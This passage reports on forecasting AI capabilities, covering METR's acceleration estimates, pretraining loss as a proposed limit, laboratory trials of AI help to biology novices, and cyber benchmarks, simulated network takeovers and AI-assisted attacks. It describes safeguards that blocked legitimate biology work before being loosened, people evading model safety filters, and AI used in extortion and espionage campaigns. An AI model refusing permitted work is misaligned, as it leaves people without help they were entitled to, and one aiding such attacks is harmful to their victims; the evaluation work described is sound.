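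By the autumn there were more models to fit. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. If a company had set its threshold at a doubling, this result could not establish whether the threshold had been crossed, because the interval includes values both below and above 2.

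A jump can look like a change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. A single 14-point jump on top of the old trend would produce the same gain over one year. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, so the estimated lasting acceleration depends on how much of the rise the analyst attributes to the jump.

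The cause is just as disputed. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale training of reasoning, which had produced the same speed-up at OpenAI a year earlier, in 2024. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers.

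In *Rosetta Stone*'s simulations, the index usually showed a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but the method's false-alarm rate of 38% makes such a signal hard to trust. If one history in ten contains a real doubling and the method detects every one, only 23% of alarms are real. Waiting for more data reduces false alarms but delays detection, and in three months at double speed, models make as much progress as they used to make in six.

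### Pretraining loss

Developers can also measure a language model's loss, which needs no exam questions. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss.

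Loss has no percentage limit, but it can't fall below zero, and its practical floor is higher because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. An unknown floor poses the same problem for forecasting as an unknown ceiling.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

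A forecast that extended the old trend would have been badly wrong within months. Over the nine months after the break, the old line gives a fall of 0.017, while the new one gives a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Because the earlier data were regular and covered over three years, a narrow interval around the old line would have seemed well justified.

The steep fall may be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its leaders described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample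 of code is small.

Loss also doesn't measure anything models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get feedback. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

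In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss figures broke their trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, the MCI, did not. In a December 5 note, METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. If so, a better pretrained model would not necessarily raise either index immediately.

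OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that a limit on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning. Companies would then have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, although it brings alignment problems of its own, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

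A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite and it complies with every limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a wider agreement.

For a forecaster, whether the faster progress is gw's catch-up or a lasting acceleration matters more than the exact slope. Loss should fall by about 0.02 in the next year if the catch-up is over, or by about 0.16 if the new rate holds. Too few models have been released since February to tell which will happen.

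## Biology: expert-level scores and what laboratory trials found

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring human experts on written biology tests. Researchers have since tried to measure whether models of that generation help untrained people do real laboratory work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions. Each question lists several statements, sometimes with an image, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the true statements and no false ones.

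This format makes scores look low. If every question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one independently, guessing earns 1/32, or about 3%. Someone who judges 80% of the statements correctly scores only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions to convert test scores into accuracy per statement.

| Test-taker | Score | Accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
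| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% | 74% |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 48.3% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% | 89% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. o3 still outscored 94% of them on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio, which helped create the test, has also tested an unreleased model that outscored every other model it had tested.

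Models passed the experts when the best scores were still far below 100%. The logit of the best score in the table rose by 0.55 between April 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, the best score would reach 90% in the autumn of 2029, more than four years after models passed the experts. This estimate is rough, because two thirds of the rise came in the last two months. But a developer that waited for the test to saturate before adding safeguards would clearly be adding them years after models reached expert level on it.

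On most other biology tests, the two dates were closer together. Epoch AI found that in early 2023 models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, then quickly passed them and reached nearly perfect scores. Models also passed the human level on an older test of planning molecular cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA). *LABBench2* (2026) replaced that test with a harder version that asks for a complete design.

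Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On two tests related to the VCT, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on the rest. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 70% of the others right, counting refusals as errors gives it a score of 35%. That score fairly measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it may understate what someone could get by evading the safeguards.

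The VCT also leaves out most of what a novice would find difficult. For each question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, described it in technical terms and listed possible explanations. A novice would have to do all this alone and also recognise when the advice was wrong.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the largest and longest laboratory trial of this question (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

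The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to find suitable methods and choose the right materials from a long inventory. They could try each task as often as they liked.

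The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included o3 and Claude Opus 4. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The table shows the results for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

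| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference on the core tasks is too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

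The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which checks only whether the models helped. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because people chose whether to keep attending after they knew their group, and because the researchers compared several tasks, which makes one low P-value more likely to arise by chance.

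Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they planned only after the trial. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that 28% would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

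They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, but these results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A more careful analysis of progress gave a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped more people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have increased the number who finished.

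The successes were concentrated in a few people. If success on each core task had been independent of the others, only about 1% of the internet group would have completed all three (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), but 6.6% did. This is partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Even so, the average novice's results may not show what the most able novices can do.

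### Large gains on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found a very different result on computer-based tasks. Novices answered questions from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little over threefold. The published 4.16-fold gain (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) compares odds, not accuracy.

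On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. o3, the best available model, scored 43.8% on its own, so the novices would often have done better by leaving the whole question to a model.

Only ten people answered the written tests, including the VCT. Each alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability, but the result still depends on a small group. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer tasks. On one of these, a virology design problem, people with models did slightly worse than people without them (53% against 58%). Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so the models may have helped less. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to interpret.

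A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory did find signs of a benefit in practical work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

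If o1 made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which Active Site didn't allow. After second attempts, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but the individual attempts it describes include only two successes.

### Why the results differ

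The February study and the Active Site trial both used models from mid-2025, so better models can't explain the gap between the written and practical results. The biggest difference was the work the person still had to do. A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying a correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to keep cells alive and free of contamination, and a misjudged step may show up only days later.

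Some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An earlier version of the Los Alamos study used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

The participants' lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the Active Site trial in November, using conversation transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It found that the models had often given wrong advice on cloning, including on planning decisions that require no manual skill.

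The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials for cloning, but many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group.

If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded as often as those who did, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its cloning rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. But it shows how many successes the group could have lost to errors that a better model wouldn't make.

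Novices may also have been bad at getting help from the models. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them diagnose problems. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would not have been enough. It is less clear what better use would have achieved, because novices who can't tell good answers from bad ones don't know when to ask again.

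### Forecasts of the trial

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The table gives each group's median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
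| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Their main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do, with or without the models. Dividing their median forecast for novices with the models by their median forecast for novices without them gives a 1.3-fold benefit, compared with 2-fold for the superforecasters and 2.3-fold for the whole sample. The virologists' ratio is close to the 1.4-fold benefit that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

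Most forecasting errors about test scores have been underestimates. For example, the median respondent to an earlier survey expected models to match the best virologists on the VCT only after 2030, but they did so sooner. Here forecasters overestimated how much those models would help a novice.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

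They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold benefit in the laboratory to only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles that the trial leaves out.

### How far the trial's result extends

The low completion rate is the trial's most serious weakness. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore evidence against the very large benefit many experts expected, but it can't show that there was no benefit. A standard trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase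 from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The models used in the trial are also out of date, and no results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handled badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with 2026 models could therefore show a larger benefit, and the 7% forecast may be too low.

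Recent tests suggest, however, that the planning problem persists. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, from October 2026, models must produce complete cloning designs that would work in practice. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks even with ten attempts at each. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) attributes few of these failures to missing knowledge. Most of the failed answers were nearly correct, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. These tasks are harder than the simplified cloning task in the Active Site trial, so a model could fail many of them and still guide a novice better than o3 did.

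Models have similar trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate benchmark from *LABBench2*, tests whether AI agents can choose the next step in 20 real laboratory projects, given the projects' records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Unlike a trained biologist, a novice usually couldn't supply such hints.

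This is one reason to worry about trained users, whom the trial didn't cover. In a planning exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. But none of the plans was fully viable, and the exercise involved no laboratory work. Practical benefits may be smaller for professionals too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT finding that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

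The trial's result could be too low or too high an estimate of the real danger. A determined person could work for longer than 156 hours and learn to use the models better. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They also had models without the usual safety filters, though the filters of the time may not have been much of an obstacle, since nearly 90% of the people using models in the February study reported no difficulty getting past them.

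### How developers acted on unclear evidence

Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to use for Claude Opus 4 before any of these results existed. In a trial before the model's release in May 2025, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those with only the internet. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold (*System card*, 2025).

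The planning trial was weak evidence of real danger. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The Active Site trial began a month after the release and included the same model, but its results did not come out until February 2026. Even with those results, Anthropic could not have ruled out a 2.5-fold benefit, because the pooled interval extends to 2.62. The two figures measure different things, but neither would have justified removing the safeguards.

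Laboratory trials are too slow to settle such decisions at the time of release. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that four people worked on it for more than a year and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author recommends large trials about every six months to check what the quicker written tests mean. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT.

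By 2026 the uncertainty had moved to Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In June Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also believed that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it put expanded biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the version for general use.

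These safeguards also blocked legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August. The company continued to block work with obvious potential for misuse, such as virology and toxicology. By November, biomedical organisations could apply for access to the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

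In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace rare experts. The company kept the expanded safeguards anyway. A group called MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. The group urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent risk assessments.

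## Cybersecurity: saturated tests, simulated networks and recorded attacks

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have had to compare test scores with laboratory trials. Computer attacks are common, and victims and governments report some of them, so a forecaster can compare scores on short security exercises, success at taking over simulated networks, and reported real-world attacks.

### Short exercises

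The best score on Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, faster than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. Scores on two other tests rose even faster. In a November 2025 research note, Peters reported that a new OpenAI model scored 80% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, and 76% on OpenAI's own competition exercises. GPT-5 had scored 40% and 27% in August. On the logit scale, the two scores rose by 1.8 and 2.1 in about three months, while the Cybench score took most of the year to rise by 2.1.

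In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated both Cybench and CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score and suspected that the true maximum was lower.

The highest achievable score is much lower on ExploitGym, a newer test. Its makers estimated that models could fully exploit only 60–70% of its flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

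### Task length and the token cap

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tracks progress by the length of security tasks models can complete. It uses the time-horizon method, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

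The two doubling times lead to forecasts 16 months apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would happen by December 2028 at the slower rate and August 2027 at the faster one. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI had warned that its curve described past progress and was not a prediction.

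GPT-5.5 did almost as well, with a perfect record on five of the six tasks. Like METR's longest tasks, AISI's no longer put a useful upper limit on the best models' horizons. Suppose each of the six tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and a model's success rate falls with task length at the same rate as in the earlier examples (a β of 0.7). A model with an 80% horizon of 12 hours would then complete all six tasks 26% of the time. That rises to 87% with a horizon of 120 hours and 99% with a horizon of 1,200 hours. A perfect result is therefore plausible at all three horizons, and almost equally likely at the two longest.

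AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps old and new models comparable. But the capped results understate what models can do, and probably how fast they are improving, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

The institute acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". The evidence also doesn't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

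### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. AISI had two in early 2026. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company. No model had ever completed the other, *Cooling Tower*.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short exercises but significant improvement on the ranges. Saturation of the short exercises may explain part of this contrast. A later version of Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

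The rate of complete takeovers is also a poor basis for a trend, because it can jump after a small improvement. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes the range 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 52% of the time. The average number of steps completed, which AISI also publishes, gives earlier warning.

Unlike real targets, the two ranges had no defenders, which made attacking them much easier. The networks were also small, and the models started with access to them. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes further limitations from AISI's paper: the security software on the ranges didn't block anything, and models lost no points for setting off alerts. A model that sets off an alert at every step could get a perfect score on such a range and still fail against a company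 with an attentive security team.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results on the hardest one, which has stronger security and no planted route in. Both models solved it in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The success rate therefore went from zero to 100%, with no intermediate scores to estimate a slope from.

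According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, *Zero Energy* had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their safeguards.

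Other features of the test make the result an underestimate. More computing power or better tools might have improved the models' performance. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what most developers' thresholds concern.

The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. At the same price per token, the 2.5 million tokens allowed on AISI's short tasks would cost about $6, far less than an attacker would spend on a valuable target.

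### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a way to reduce the risks of broad release. Those organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

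Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to exploit known ones.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit security flaws into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had missed this gap between the two models because some compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others relied on nearly saturated tests. The gap became visible once newer, harder tests came out.

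The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no unsaturated test measured this ability in source code. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The number was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

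Results from curl, an open-source software project, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. However, curl is only one project, and its code had been checked unusually well. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

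The review supports treating Mythos Preview as an unusual risk, but appeared two months after Anthropic had to decide. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend exactly would have expected such a model around November.

### Attacks in the world

Criminals and spies were using AI in cyberattacks before any model saturated Cybench. Peters cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that someone with little skill had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets, and that Claude had done an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

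On August 19, 2026, American agencies warned of an "active threat" to industrial control equipment from attackers using AI-generated tools (Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest official account on November 24. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using software, designed for authorised security testing, that lets AI models run attacks largely on their own. They combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access to commercial models, bought from illegal resellers.

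None of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks were new. The NCSC said the tools were fast, thorough and cheap to run, and judged that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It did not say how many attacks there were, so the size of the rise is unknown.

Japan does publish numbers, because companies there must report breaches of personal data. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access each month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose fivefold, from about 10 to 52.

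The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports, since one attack on a shared service can affect many companies. In November, an attack on one Japanese provider caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. The regulator's count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. It doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so any estimate of AI's role in the increase is a guess.

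On December 5, the FBI warned of "largely automated cyberattacks" in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) (American agencies now call AI "super intelligence"). The campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, points out that the notice broadened a November 13 alert about one tool, Artex, to cover all such software. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

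### What lag do the series show?

The table shows the main events side by side. Dates in the last column are attack dates where known, and announcement dates otherwise.

| Date | Short exercises | Simulated networks | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CVE-Bench at 40% | | Extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations |
| November 2025 | Cybench at 82% | | Espionage campaign against about 30 targets |
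| April 2026 | Cybench saturated | First completion of *The Last Ones* | |
| August 2026 | | | American warning about industrial equipment |
| September 2026 | | | Start of the rise seen by the NCSC |
| October 2026 | | | Jump in Japanese reports; campaigns described by the FBI |
| December 2026 | | *Zero Energy* solved in every completed run | |

The lag in this table can be positive or negative, depending on which events a forecaster compares. The rise in attacks began about ten months after models reached 82% on Cybench, and about five months after they saturated it and first completed a range. But the extortion campaign became public eight months before saturation, and the *Zero Energy* result came three months after the rise in attacks began.

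Data from one domain over one year cannot establish how long attacks lag behind AI ability. The table contains a single broad rise in attacks, and almost every AI score rose before it, so any of those scores could seem to have predicted it. To estimate the lag, a forecaster would need to see attacks rise after several separate jumps in ability and stay level when ability did.

Official warnings also lag behind the attacks. On November 13, the FBI warned that Artex had been misused since at least August. On November 3, the NCSC's annual report described a surge in the discovery of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both statements can be true if attackers were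 mostly using old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws. In that case, the ability that worried Anthropic in April had little to do with the autumn attacks.

Tests of what models can do alone may also give warning too late. In June 2025, Peters estimated that the best models could complete six-minute security tasks half the time. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign. A person who chooses the targets, splits the work into short tasks and checks the results doesn't need a model that can work alone for hours.

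### Cost, access and defence

The timing of the autumn attacks fits attackers' access to AI tools better than it fits test scores. Most attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview in April, however well it scored. Artex came out in July as free software, and attackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). It kept spreading after its removal from GitHub on October 8. A count of Artex control panels visible on the internet found 8,427 by late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

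Free software can't fully explain the rise, because it is only as good as the model that runs it. Models probably had to reach a certain level of ability first, and the rise then started when cheap models with that ability and convenient software were both available. If so, forecasting the best score of any openly available model would be more useful than forecasting the best score overall.

Lower costs can lead to more attacks even if models get no better at carrying them out. Suppose one in fifty attempts to break into a company succeeds and a success earns the attacker $5,000, so an attempt brings in $100 on average. An attacker loses money if each attempt takes $300 of a skilled person's time. Once software can make the same attempt for $30, attacking becomes profitable, and the attacker has a reason to try thousands of companies. The success rate is still 2%, so a benchmark would show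 no change.

Test costs suggest that the price of taking over a network is falling quickly. In the same Hacker News thread, a commenter estimated that a full takeover of *The Last Ones* with Mythos Preview cost around $10,000. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a better-protected network for $168. The difference is about sixtyfold, which a score reported without costs would not show, though the first figure is one person's rough estimate and the two may not cover the same expenses.

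Defenders' responses can delay or prevent attacks. According to Martin, by November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Project Glasswing may therefore have removed some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with later models, though nobody can count the attacks this prevented.

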